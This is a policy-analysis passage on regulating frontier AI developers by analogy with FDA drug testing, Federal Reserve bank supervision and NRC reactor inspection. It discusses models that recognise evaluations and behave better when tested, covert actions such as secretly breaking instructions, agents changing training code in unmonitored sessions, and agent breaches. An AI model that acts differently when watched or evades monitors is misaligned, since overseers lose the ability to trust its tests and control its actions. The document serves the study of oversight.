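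The formula leaves out an agency's options to order more tests or allow a limited release. It also doesn't account for the fact that the people who would suffer from a dangerous model may not be the people who benefit from a safe one. Nor does it fit the rule that a reactor must have adequate protection regardless of cost. For AI, nobody can yet estimate *p* reliably. But the formula shows how small the remaining doubt must be when the possible loss is enormous. If an unsafe model could cause $10 trillion of damage, and a safe one would bring the same $10 billion benefit, an agency should accept at most about a one-in-1,000 chance that the model was unsafe.

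### Three million tests

Testers can show that a model is safe by testing it many times and counting the failures. If a model fails once in every 100 trials on average, the probability that it passes 300 independent trials in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. So testers who see no failures in 300 trials can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 1 per cent.

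Under the statistical rule of three, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. A drug trial of 3,000 patients in which nobody suffers a particular side effect can exclude a rate much above one in 1,000. To show that a model fails no more than once in a million uses, a developer would need about three million independent tests without a failure. At that rate, a service handling a billion requests a day would still fail 1,000 times a day.

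A large developer can run three million short tests, whereas a drug company could never recruit three million patients. But the rule also requires that the trials be independent and resemble real use, and tests of AI models usually meet neither condition.

Trials are independent if, once testers know the overall failure rate, the result of one doesn't help them predict the result of another. A developer might produce three million test questions by having another model reword 300 originals. If the rewording makes little difference, the developer has learned roughly as much as it would from 300 trials, and can claim an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 per cent, not one in a million. Harmful failures also cluster after release. Every copy of a model has the same weights, whereas patients' bodies differ, so a jailbreak that works on one copy may work on all of them.

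Real use also differs from a random sample of test questions. An attacker keeps changing a request until the model complies, whereas nothing directs a drug's side effects toward the patients they can harm most. The model may also have new tools, longer tasks or different instructions after release. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug regulators usually know where to look for harm. Many drugs put heavy demands on the liver, for example, and researchers have established ways to measure liver damage. Testers of a general-purpose model have no comparable guide to where harm might occur.

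Tests of dangerous knowledge are also better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If a model gives one correct plan for a cyberattack, testers know it has that ability, but if it gives none, they may have asked badly, or given it too little time or the wrong tools. Repeating the same poor test would not settle whether the model has the ability.

### Models that recognise tests

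A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. Given a randomly chosen test and a randomly chosen real case, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's best models, would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time. The human comparison group did better, at about 92 per cent.

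This experiment showed that models could tell the difference, but not that doing so affected their conduct. Research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, provided some evidence in September 2025 that it does. They trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction. Covert actions fell from 13 per cent of test cases to 0.4 per cent, but the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. Further experiments indicated that this awareness reduced covert behaviour, so the training may have worked less well than the figures suggest.

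Anthropic found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released the same month. In about 13 per cent of the conversations in an automated audit, the model wrote that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising tests, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, although the model generally still behaved no worse than its predecessors.

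Suppose a model recognises 99 tests out of 100 and always behaves well when it does. Of three million trials without a failure, only 30,000 would provide evidence about real use. The bound on the failure rate would be one in 10,000, a hundred times weaker than the developer thought. The developer would not know this, because it cannot reliably identify the trials the model failed to recognise as tests, and a model that is aware of a test may leave that out of its written reasoning.

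Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, for example by replaying the beginnings of real conversations. This helps most with ordinary chat. An agent working in a company's computer system can check file dates, network connections and many other clues, and testers have to get all of them right in an artificial environment.

### Safety cases

Nobody can directly count failures at such low rates, so several researchers have proposed that developers write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators have long required them for nuclear sites, and extended the requirement to offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The operator chooses how to make the argument, and the regulator looks for weaknesses in it.

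For AI, *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes several arguments a developer might make, including that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, and that it can be trusted not to try. The first argument is the simplest but gets weaker as models improve. The third depends heavily on behavioural tests, which a model may recognise as tests.

An argument from controls can require far fewer tests than measuring the overall failure rate directly. Suppose a harmful request has to get past the model's own refusal, a program that checks the answer and a monitor that closes suspicious accounts. If each misses one attempt in 100, and they fail independently, only one attempt in a million succeeds. A developer could support each 1 per cent figure with a few hundred good tests instead of three million. But the calculation assumes independence, and that assumption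 failed at Fukushima. A request written in an obscure code might get past all three safeguards, and then the true rate could be close to one in 100. The most useful tests would therefore try to defeat all the safeguards together.

Anthropic has published arguments of this kind about sabotage. In a 2025 report, it examined whether Claude Opus 4 might act against the company's interests from inside. It concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible", based on the model's observed behaviour, its limited ability to act secretly and the company's monitoring. METR, the evaluation organisation, reviewed the report and broadly agreed with the conclusion but disputed parts of the reasoning. Anthropic produced a similar report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

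Unlike a list of test scores, the reports let outsiders challenge specific assumptions. But "very low" is hard to compare with any threshold. If the possible loss were $1 trillion and the benefit $10 billion, a risk of 0.1 per cent would be acceptable and a risk of 3 per cent would not, yet either might be described as "very low". Asking for a rough numerical range would reveal more of the disagreement, even if the numbers were unreliable.

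Preparing a safety case can also turn into defending a decision already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that its safety case had missed dangers it should have revealed, partly because the people who prepared it assumed from the start that an aircraft with decades of service was safe. A developer that wants to release a model next month has a stronger incentive to make the same mistake. An AI regulator would need its own experts to look for evidence against the developer's case, with enough access to run their own tests.

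### What "cannot rule out" proves

Developers have also added safeguards before they had proof of danger. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger security and restrictions to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that the model crossed its danger threshold. In one small trial, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63 per cent with the model's help, compared with 25 per cent for people using only the internet. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

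This was sensible in both cases. If extra safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm of a biological attack, the developer should add them even when the danger is improbable. But such a finding concerns the model's abilities. Showing that the safeguards are strong enough requires separate evidence, such as the results of sustained attempts to defeat them.

The finding that a danger cannot be ruled out may also become less informative as models improve. By early 2026, Anthropic considered its threshold for automated AI research too unclear to tell whether Opus 4.6 had crossed it, and wrote the sabotage report as a precaution. If a company can no longer rule out a danger for any new model, the finding stops distinguishing one release from another, and the company would have to say how much risk remains after its safeguards.

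The legal consequence of such a finding would depend on who bore the burden of proof. If a drug company could not rule out that its drug did more harm than good, the FDA would have good reason to withhold approval. A bank supervisor who could not rule out material harm would lack grounds to call a practice unsafe or unsound under the new rule, which requires that harm be likely. AI developers currently choose their own response, and in these cases they released the models with additional safeguards.

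## Continuous supervision of banks

Bank supervisors seldom have to prove that a practice is unsafe or unsound, because most banks fix a problem long before legal proceedings begin. An examiner raises the problem in a meeting, then in a letter, and finally in a rating. Tarullo points out that most of these communications are not legally binding, but that banks usually act on them anyway.

### A year at a large bank

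The Federal Reserve's twelve regional Reserve Banks assign dedicated teams to the large banking companies in their districts. For much of the year, each team reads its bank's internal documents, such as daily cash reports, records of breaches of the bank's own risk limits, and board papers. The team also meets executives and directors, and compares their account of the business with market data and its own analysis.

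Federal law requires an on-site examination every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. At a large bank, supervisors spread the work over a series of targeted examinations, each on one subject such as car loans or a pricing model. In a "horizontal" examination, they study one subject at several banks at once, so they can see which banks have unusual practices.

Suppose a bank doubles its lending to builders of data centres in six months. The supervisory team asks for a list of the loans, picks 60 files and checks whether the loan officers verified that each building had a tenant. It then interviews the officers and whoever approved exceptions to the bank's lending policy. If 15 of the loans rely only on the builder's forecast, the team sends the bank a "matter requiring attention", with a timetable for correcting the problem. The bank drafts a plan, and the team approves it and tracks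 its progress. For urgent problems, the team issues a "matter requiring immediate attention".

A bank that falls behind in addressing supervisors' criticisms may have to sign a memorandum of understanding, a confidential agreement to make specific changes. After that, supervisors can issue public orders and fines. They can also restrict the bank's growth or dividends, or delay a merger. Tarullo observes that banks may work considerably harder to address old criticisms when they have a merger awaiting approval.

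Once a year, the supervisors summarize their conclusions in confidential ratings. They rate the bank itself under CAMELS, which stands for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Each component and the bank overall receive a score from 1 (best) to 5. The Federal Reserve rates the largest parent companies under a separate system, which grades capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. A bank with a poor rating pays more for deposit insurance, may need approval to change its directors or senior managers, and can lose the "well managed" status that the law requires of groups combining commercial and investment banking.

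### Why detailed rules are not enough

Federal banking regulations fill half a dozen volumes, but Tarullo argues that supervisors still need examiners' judgment. Officials can measure emissions from a chimney but not a bank's risk of failure, so the rules have to rely on substitutes. The main one is capital, and banks must hold more of it against assets that have been riskier in the past. A bank can obey such a rule and still become much more dangerous than the officials who wrote it intended.

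Credit lines, which are promises to lend on request, are a classic example. Early international rules required banks to hold capital only against lines longer than a year. Under the usual minimum requirement, a $100 million line lasting 13 months needed about $4 million of capital, while a 364-day line needed none. Banks responded by offering many lines of just under a year. After the 2008 crisis, regulators imposed charges on all committed lines. Tarullo has heard that some banks now offer lines that are formally uncommitted but informally assure borrowers that the money will be there. Banks do not formally report these arrangements, so an official would probably have to be inside the bank to notice them.

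Investors can't easily see such dangers either. A balance sheet may show $10 billion of property loans without showing how carefully the bank checked the borrowers, and borrowers often keep up payments on badly made loans until a recession. The danger can also grow quickly, because a bank can move money into a new kind of lending faster than a manufacturer can switch to a new product.

Supervision should burden the economy less than requiring far more capital from every bank, provided that examiners find the banks that need attention. Congress could dispense with examiners by setting such a requirement, but it would burden careful banks along with careless ones, reduce lending, and probably drive some lending to less regulated firms.

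### Two studies of supervision at work

Supervisors spend the most time on banks that already worry them, so comparing heavily supervised banks with lightly supervised ones would be misleading. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) avoided this problem by comparing the five largest banks in each Federal Reserve district with similar banks in other districts. In 2014 the largest banking company in the New York district had $2.6 trillion of assets, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A medium-sized bank may therefore be among the five largest in one district but not in another. Examiners' time records confirmed that the top five received more attention than similar banks elsewhere. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, reported that examiners spent 15 to 50 per cent more hours on them.

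The economists matched top-ranked banks, which are supervised more closely, with similar banks in other districts and compared their performance from 1991 to 2014. The closely supervised banks had bad-loan ratios about 15 to 25 per cent lower, though not for consumer loans, perhaps because lenders rely on credit scores for those and an examiner has less to add. Their earnings fluctuated only 60 per cent as much as their peers', and the advantage was greatest in recessions, according to Liberty Street Economics' *How Does Supervision Affect Bank Performance during Downturns?* (2020). They were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly. Hirtle and colleagues associate 20 per cent more supervisory hours with earnings volatility 9 to 10 per cent lower, which they equate to 1.5 to 2 percentage points of extra capital.

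These results are encouraging, but the matching may have missed some advantage of being a leading local bank, such as loyal customers. Large banks also fail too rarely to compare failure rates, so the study relies on bad loans and volatility. The economists could not tell which of the examiners' actions helped. They suggest that supervisors' interest may give a bank's risk managers more influence over colleagues who want to lend more. All three economists worked for the New York Fed, which is itself a supervisor, though the *Journal of Finance* published the study in 2020.

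In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) examined whether different supervisors rate the same bank the same way. Since the mid-1990s, federal and state examiners have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a fixed schedule that doesn't depend on the bank's condition. Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners lowered a bank's CAMELS rating almost twice as often as state examiners, who were more likely to raise it. The two disagreed most about management, the component that depends most on judgement.

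The evidence favours the federal examiners' stricter ratings. Banks in states whose examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts failed more often and were less likely to repay the government's rescue money after the 2008 crisis. State examiners were more lenient where unemployment was high, which suggests that they worried about damaging the local economy. They also tended to be more lenient where they had less money and fewer skilled staff. The rotation applied only to banks already rated 1 or 2, most of them small, so the gap between state and federal ratings may be different for a giant bank.

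Neither study establishes whether supervisors will catch a serious weakness at a bank that obeys the rules, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did not catch one in time.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and quadrupled in size within a few years. At the end of 2022, 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45 per cent across the industry, so its depositors had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of that money into long-term government-backed bonds. Each rise of one percentage point in long-term interest rates cut the bonds' market value by about 6 per cent, and rates rose fast in 2022. The bank reported $15 billion of equity, but at market prices it was insolvent by about $3 billion. It still met its capital requirements comfortably, because the rules let a bank of its size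 ignore such losses until it sold the bonds.

The Federal Reserve reviewed its own performance in April 2023 and released many supervisory documents that it normally keeps confidential. The documents show that examiners had found many problems.

| Date | What examiners found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | Six problems with the bank's liquidity stress tests, emergency funding plan and liquidity management | The bank kept its satisfactory overall rating until the next summer |
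| May 2022 | Weak board oversight, risk management and internal audit | Supervisors lowered its management and governance ratings in August |
| July 2022 | A shortfall in the bank's own liquidity stress test | No action; supervisors may have accepted that the shortfall was merely "operational" |
| August 2022 | Deficient governance and controls | Supervisors began work on a memorandum of understanding, which they never finished |
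| November 2022 | Faults in how the bank modelled interest-rate risk | Supervisors planned another downgrade, but the bank failed first |

On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, and regulators closed it that day. At the time it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers.

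A former senior supervisor told Tarullo that "everything" had gone wrong. Examiners, for example, paid much more attention to the bank's process for managing liquidity than to its actual liquidity. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that the bank's growing holdings of government-backed bonds had reassured them. Such bonds are very likely to be repaid, but a bank that must sell them early may get much less than it paid. When the bank's own models gave alarming results, it changed the models' assumptions instead of its practices, and examiners did not respond firmly. A model run by Federal Reserve staff in Washington also indicated a possible liquidity problem, but nobody followed up.

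Supervisors were also slow to act on the problems they recognised. In 2021 the bank had moved from the Federal Reserve's programme for regional banks to its programme for large ones, so a new team was learning about the bank while it grew very rapidly. The Federal Reserve's review found that staff had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before drawing conclusions. The documents do not establish how much of the delay came from examiners and how much from the superiors who reviewed their recommendations.

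Tarullo warns against judging the whole system by this case. Outsiders usually see supervisors' papers only after a bank has failed, and they do not hear about failures that an examiner's letter prevented.

### Tarullo's missing standard

Tarullo, a Federal Reserve governor from 2009 to 2017, nevertheless expects such lapses to recur even under officials who believe in strong supervision. One reason is that neither Congress nor the agencies have explained what supervision is meant to achieve beyond enforcing capital and liquidity rules. In the 1960s, when there were few detailed rules, supervisors effectively decided how much risk society would accept in return for more lending. Capital and liquidity rules now largely determine that level of risk. When a bank that met the rules fails, supervisors are therefore easy to blame even if nobody can readily say what they should have done.

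He proposes that supervisors preserve the level of safety the rules were meant to achieve. They should find practices that undermine it, but not quietly demand more than the rules do. By this standard, the failure at Silicon Valley Bank is clear, because capital rules exist so that a bank can absorb its losses, and this bank could not have absorbed the losses it already had.

Tarullo's other main argument is that career concerns discourage examiners from looking beyond their leaders' priorities. Senior officials cannot follow everything an examiner does, so they set priorities, which accumulate over time into a checklist. An examiner who works through the list is fairly safe from criticism, but one who neglects an item to pursue a private suspicion risks a rebuff, and a bank that hears of it may stop listening to that examiner. Tarullo has asked many supervisors whether the fear of missing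 a future failure outweighs these risks. They generally replied that a failure is unlikely and distant, while the penalty for departing from the leadership's priorities is immediate. He admits that this evidence is anecdotal, but it would explain how examiners can pester banks about minor matters on the list and overlook something unexpected that could ruin a bank.

Supervisors also face political pressure and have too few skilled staff. In 2006 the agencies proposed guidance to restrain lending on commercial property, and members of Congress from both parties complained that it would harm growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many of them after heavy losses on such loans. The largest banks have also grown faster than the staff who supervise them. The five largest banking companies had $2.3 trillion of assets in 1999 and $13.2 trillion in 2024, more than three times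 as much after inflation. The Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by about half between 2001 and 2022.

The Federal Reserve has used committees of examiners, economists and market specialists to supervise eight American banks whose failure could endanger the global financial system. The committees let members raise tentative concerns informally. Tarullo thinks this arrangement is better, but too expensive to extend to thousands of banks. He puts more hope in an AI model that would search confidential reports for anomalies. Supervisors would have to investigate each warning and record their response. Career concerns would not influence the model's warnings, but their value would still depend on whether senior officials wanted to hear them.

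### Cuts and rule changes in 2025 and 2026

The banking agencies have moved towards lighter supervision. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve announced plans to cut supervision staff by 30 per cent. The next month it changed its rating system so that a large banking company with satisfactory capital and liquidity can count as "well managed" even if its governance and controls are deficient. Since April 2026 Federal Reserve examiners have needed specific approval for any horizontal examination. The Federal Reserve's leaders have also told examiners to concentrate on "material financial risks" and pay less attention to processes and documentation, in line with the narrower definition of unsafe practices that the OCC and FDIC proposed in October 2025.

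The critics of process have a point, since too much attention to process was part of the trouble at Silicon Valley Bank. But bad management often becomes visible before the losses do. In August 2022, the bank's parent company was rated deficient only in governance, so it would have counted as well managed under the new system. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the "processes" that examiners now neglect include checking the models banks use to calculate their own risk. Tarullo expects the effects to remain unknown until a shock produces unexpectedly large losses.

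### An examiner at an AI developer

No American agency yet stations examiners at an AI developer. If one did so on the banking model, its examiners would probably begin with documents the company already produces for itself, such as the results of its capability tests, including tests it abandoned, and records of how it divides computing power among customers, research and safety work. They would also want reports of agents that exceeded their instructions and a log of everyone who had access to the model weights. The minutes of the meeting that approved a release might be more revealing than the published safety framework, because they would show which objections executives had heard and overruled.

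The examiners would interview executives, directors, the people who run the tests, the engineers who can shut down a group of agents, and any researcher who had opposed a release. Specific questions would work best, such as who changed the pass mark for a test and whether they had already seen the model's score. Silicon Valley Bank changed its assumptions when its models gave unfavorable results, and a developer with a launch date faces the same temptation.

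A targeted examination might look at how the company monitors agents that write its training code. An invented finding could read:

> Company policy requires a working monitor on every agent that can change training code. In a sample of 200 sessions from August, 38 had no working monitor, and the agent changed the code in 9 of those. No executive had approved an exception. By 30 November the company must block unmonitored sessions and give examiners the results of an independent attempt to defeat the block.

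An examiner could write this without knowing how dangerous the model was, because the company had broken its own policy. But an examiner told to consider only material financial risks would have had no reason to look. An objection to using the same model as both worker and monitor would be harder to support, because it would rest on judgement. Management ratings also rest on judgement, and state and federal bank examiners disagreed most on those.

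Horizontal examinations would suit such a small industry. An examiner who had seen how five developers isolate their most dangerous tests could tell the weakest one that its precautions fell short of the others', without revealing a competitor's methods. The banking argument for constant access also applies well to AI, because a developer can quickly move chips from serving customers to training a new model or running thousands of agents, and outsiders would probably not notice.

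### A warning system for the whole industry

Supervisors who examine companies one at a time can miss a danger building up in all of them. Before 2008, many banks held similar mortgage investments, and when some sold in a hurry, falling prices damaged the others. Macro-prudential regulation tries to control this shared risk across the financial system. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a 2026 proposal, applies the idea to the models that developers use internally. For example, developers might all rely on a monitoring technique that fails in the same way everywhere.

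The first of the proposal's two layers is an early-warning system for dangerous capabilities, signs of autonomy and security breaches. Reports would go to a government clearinghouse, which would pass them to working groups of defenders in the relevant field. A report about biological weapons, for instance, might go to specialists in disease control.

The second layer would use Effective Compute-at-Risk, Cumulative Red-Team Hours and an Alignment Robustness Score as its measures. Faster growth in capability would automatically trigger stronger safeguards, much as a bank needs more capital when it holds riskier assets. This could prevent delays like the one at Silicon Valley Bank, because nobody would have to persuade others before the safeguards tightened.

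However, the measures are weaker than the bank ratios they are modelled on. Capital absorbs a loss whatever caused it, even if the examiners misunderstood the bank. Red-team hours help only if the testers look in the right places and the company fixes what they find. A developer could also accumulate hours with little effort by repeating easy tests, much as banks once avoided capital charges with 364-day credit lines. The proposal identifies seven ways the system could fail and suggests validating it through exercises, which would need to include a developer trying to look safer than it is.

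### Measuring an AI developer's condition

An annual rating like a bank's would poorly suit a developer that releases several models a year, and even a finding with a six-month deadline could outlast the model it concerned. A deeper problem with transferring Tarullo's standard is that his supervisors protect a level of safety already set by banking rules, while no American law sets such a level for frontier models. Unless Congress set one first, AI examiners would have to decide for themselves how much danger to accept in return for useful technology.

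The greatest difficulty is that there is no agreed way to measure an AI developer's condition. Bank examiners disagree about management, but they start from standard quarterly reports and know from past failures which figures tend to deteriorate first. A model's score on a hacking test depends on the tools and time the model is given, and developers largely choose their own tests. There is also no comparable history of failures to check a developer's rating against. An economist repeating the study by Hirtle and colleagues with AI companies instead of banks would have no obvious substitute for bad loans or volatile earnings. Counting reported incidents would not work well, because a company that looked harder would find more.

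Examiners could start with narrower figures that they can verify, such as the share of agent sessions with a working monitor or the time a company needs to shut down every copy of a model. A good result on either would not show that the company was safe, but a failure to produce the figures would be the examiners' first finding.

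## Inspecting reactors after they are licensed

The NRC used to rate nuclear plants much as bank supervisors rate banks. Every 12 to 24 months its staff graded each plant's operations, maintenance, engineering and support, and twice a year senior managers put the weakest plants on a "watch list". According to NRC staff in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), people considered the grades inconsistent, highly subjective and opaque. The evidence was often out of date, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards* notes that an owner could dismiss criticism because the examples were nearly two years old. The watch list led to little except more observation. The Dresden plant in Illinois spent nearly eight of the scheme's last ten years on the list, according to the same group's *Reactor Oversight Process*.

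In April 2000 the NRC replaced the grades with the Reactor Oversight Process, which still governs the inspection of large American reactors. The process is a form of supervision inside a licensing regime, but an NRC inspector has less discretion than a bank examiner because the process largely determines in advance how serious a fault is and how the agency will respond.

### From a fault to a response

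The process divides safety into seven areas, called cornerstones. Three concern reactor accidents: the events that can start one, the pumps and generators that limit the damage, and the barriers that keep radioactivity inside. The other four are emergency preparedness, the public's exposure to radiation, workers' exposure, and security. NRC's *ROP Framework* adds three matters that affect every cornerstone: how people work, how well the company finds and fixes its own problems, and whether workers feel free to raise concerns.

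Every quarter the company reports 17 performance indicators, including unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, leakage of cooling water, and how well staff perform in emergency drills. Each indicator has a colour, from green (as expected) through white and yellow to red. More than three unplanned shutdowns in 7,000 hours, for example, turns that indicator white. The NRC publishes all the indicators except the one on security.

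Inspectors check what the indicators don't measure. Every plant receives a set of "baseline" inspections, however good its record, and inspectors use some of these to check that the company's figures are accurate. At least two resident inspectors at each plant do much of this work, and specialists visit from the regional offices to examine subjects such as engineering or radiation protection. Before recent cuts, the baseline inspections took about 2,000 hours a year at a typical two-reactor site.

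Inspectors' findings have the same four colours. For faults in reactor equipment, NRC (2015) guidance bases the colour mainly on how much the fault raised the yearly chance of damage to the core. The agency then looks up its response in a table called the action matrix, which has five columns. This is what a single finding does to a plant with an otherwise clean record:

| Colour of finding | Added yearly chance of core damage | Column | Response |
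|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in a million | 1 | The company corrects the fault, and baseline inspection continues |
| White | 1 to 10 in a million | 2 | A supplementary inspection |
| Yellow | 10 to 100 in a million | 3 | A broader supplementary inspection |
| Red | More than 100 in a million | 4 | A major inspection of the whole plant, with senior officials involved |

A plant in the fifth column may not operate.

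Suppose a technician fits the wrong part to an emergency pump, and an inspector discovers three months later that the pump would not have started. Analysts calculate that losing the pump raises the chance of core damage by 12 in a million per year. Because the fault lasted a quarter of a year, the increase is 3 in a million, and the finding is white. If the fault had lasted a year, the finding would have been yellow. The finding is white even though no accident happened, because under NRC (2000) guidance analysts count all the accidents that could have begun while the fault existed. The plant moves to the second column, and the NRC sends inspectors to check that the company understands why the technician used the wrong part and has prevented it from happening again.

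Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors spent months preparing a memorandum that they never finished. At a nuclear plant, by contrast, nobody has to argue for a supplementary inspection once the colour rating is settled. Disputes are instead about the rating, and the company's own staff may take part in the analysis that determines it.

Inspectors still have to judge whether a small problem is "more than minor" and so belongs in a report. The NRC's regions applied this test differently, which produced a gap in their numbers of green findings that peaked in 2013. Training narrowed the gap, but staff still considered the test subjective. This was a milder version of the inconsistency that economists found between state and federal bank examiners.

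### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes, and over several years the acid had eaten through the six-inch lid, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick at that spot. The lining had bulged and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst and the backup systems had then failed, the core would probably have melted, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

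The plant's indicators had looked good, and none of them measured corrosion of the lid. But the resident inspectors knew about boric acid on the lid and about air monitors clogged with it, and during a shutdown in 2000 one of them saw a picture of the rusty deposits. They did not realise what these signs meant and did not fully report them to colleagues who might have understood them. The NRC also regarded the owner, FirstEnergy, as a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

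After another plant's operator found cracked tubes, the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of 2001 or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency compromised on a mid-February shutdown. GAO found that the agency had no guidance for such a decision and that its risk estimate did not account for uncertainty. The estimate was too low, yet it still exceeded the risk the agency normally accepts. The NRC (2004) replied that a draft of GAO's audit was not balanced.

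The Reactor Oversight Process does not deserve all the blame, because it was less than two years old and the corrosion probably began under the previous system. But the case exposes a weakness in any scheme of this kind, which is that officials can only assign a colour to a fault that somebody has found and understood. The NRC did not rate the corrosion red until 2003.

Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years, and the NRC continued extra inspections until 2009. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*, the agency fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, and the company paid another $28 million in a settlement with the Justice Department. An NRC task force made 51 recommendations, and the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* records that senior managers endorsed all but two. The agency required closer examination of reactor lids, trained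 inspectors to recognise corrosion, and set up a formal system for sharing lessons between plants. It also changed how it reviews a company's safety culture.

GAO thought these measures addressed corrosion better than the general problem. It recommended that the NRC find better ways to detect declining safety early and write guidance on when to shut down a plant. The NRC disagreed with both recommendations.

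### Fewer inspection hours since 2025

President Trump's executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to revise the process to reduce unnecessary burdens. A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, had already asked the agency to make inspection more efficient. In July 2025 the NRC told inspectors to examine the minimum number of items that each procedure allows, where they had previously aimed for an average number. Agency staff proposed much larger cuts in February 2026. NRC staff gave these figures for a year's baseline inspection at a typical site:

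| Area | Hours before | Hours proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Checking indicators, companies' own corrections and follow-up of events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The commissioners approved most of the plan on 25 March. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) calls the revisions the most substantial since the process began. The commissioners cut engineering inspections more than their staff had proposed. Large engineering inspections had averaged 280 hours a year, and staff wanted to replace them with a yearly visit of 175 hours. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) schedules that visit every three years instead, an average of about 58 hours a year.

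The case for the cuts rests on the plants' record. Over 25 years, the number of events and faults that brought a reactor closer to core damage fell by about 60 per cent, while baseline inspection hours fell by only 7 per cent. Some inspections also seldom found anything serious. In ten years, reviews of how companies correct their own problems produced 972 findings, of which 12 were white, and the large team visits found none of the 12. The commissioners still kept the team visits, but with fewer people and only every three years. Each plant will also keep two resident inspectors, whom NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* calls the agency's "essential eyes and ears".

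However, a good record is weaker evidence than it looks, because frequent inspection may be one reason for it. Staff warned that without large teams studying a plant's design in depth, the agency might miss hidden faults and be slower to notice declining performance. Davis-Besse had a good reputation while boric acid corrosion was causing a hidden fault, and the plan reduces the hours for reviewing that kind of corrosion. It also ends the separate procedure for checking companies' indicators and moves parts of it into other inspections.

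Under another change, a problem will generally count as a finding only if it has had an actual effect, such as making equipment inoperable. A company must still correct a fault that merely reduces a safety margin, but the inspection report will no longer list it as a green finding. Inspectors at a plant with the same problem as Davis-Besse might therefore treat acid deposits as minor until someone measured the steel underneath. The staff paper mentions an internal dissent about this change, but the NRC has not published the dissent. The paper's sign-off sheet shows that the Midwestern region, which oversees Davis-Besse, did not concur.

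In April the commissioners also voted to cut spending on security inspections by about half, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*. By 2028, plant owners will run the mock attacks that test their guards while the NRC observes, Nuclear News reports in *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Before the votes, former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane objected to relying more on the industry. She recalled in an interview for Nilsen's *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (2026) that "self-inspections" had overlooked safety problems before the Fukushima disaster. An NRC employee told Nilsen, "We have found stuff the plants did not find."

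The agency has also lost experienced people. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in spring 2026 that 510 employees had left in 16 months and only 59 had joined. More changes are likely. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reports that the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight regulations in September. Staff plan to assess the effects of the March cuts by December 2028, and the commissioners have said the agency could restore inspections if safety clearly declines.

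### Colours and indicators for AI developers

An AI agency could easily copy the action matrix, but not the colour ratings. NRC analysts can estimate that a broken pump raises the yearly risk of a reactor accident by 3 in a million because engineers have modelled how such accidents unfold and have decades of data on failing parts. There is no accepted model of how a frontier AI system would cause a catastrophe. If examiners found that nine agent sessions had run without a working monitor, they could not say whether the lapse had raised the yearly risk of catastrophe by one in a million or one in a hundred.

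The nuclear process offers a partial solution to this problem. An estimate of core damage is little use for rating a flaw in an emergency plan, so the NRC rates such flaws by which essential function failed. AI examiners could similarly count the safeguards that failed. A finding might be white if one safeguard failed and a second would have stopped the agent, yellow if only luck prevented harm, and red if the agent reached an outside system. The July breach of Hugging Face would be red under this rule. Examiners and companies would argue over whether the second safeguard would have worked, so some of the subjectivity that discredited the old plant grades would return, but the ratings would not be presented as estimates of probability.

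Developers could also report indicators every quarter. All of the following are measurable, and a company could distort any of them.
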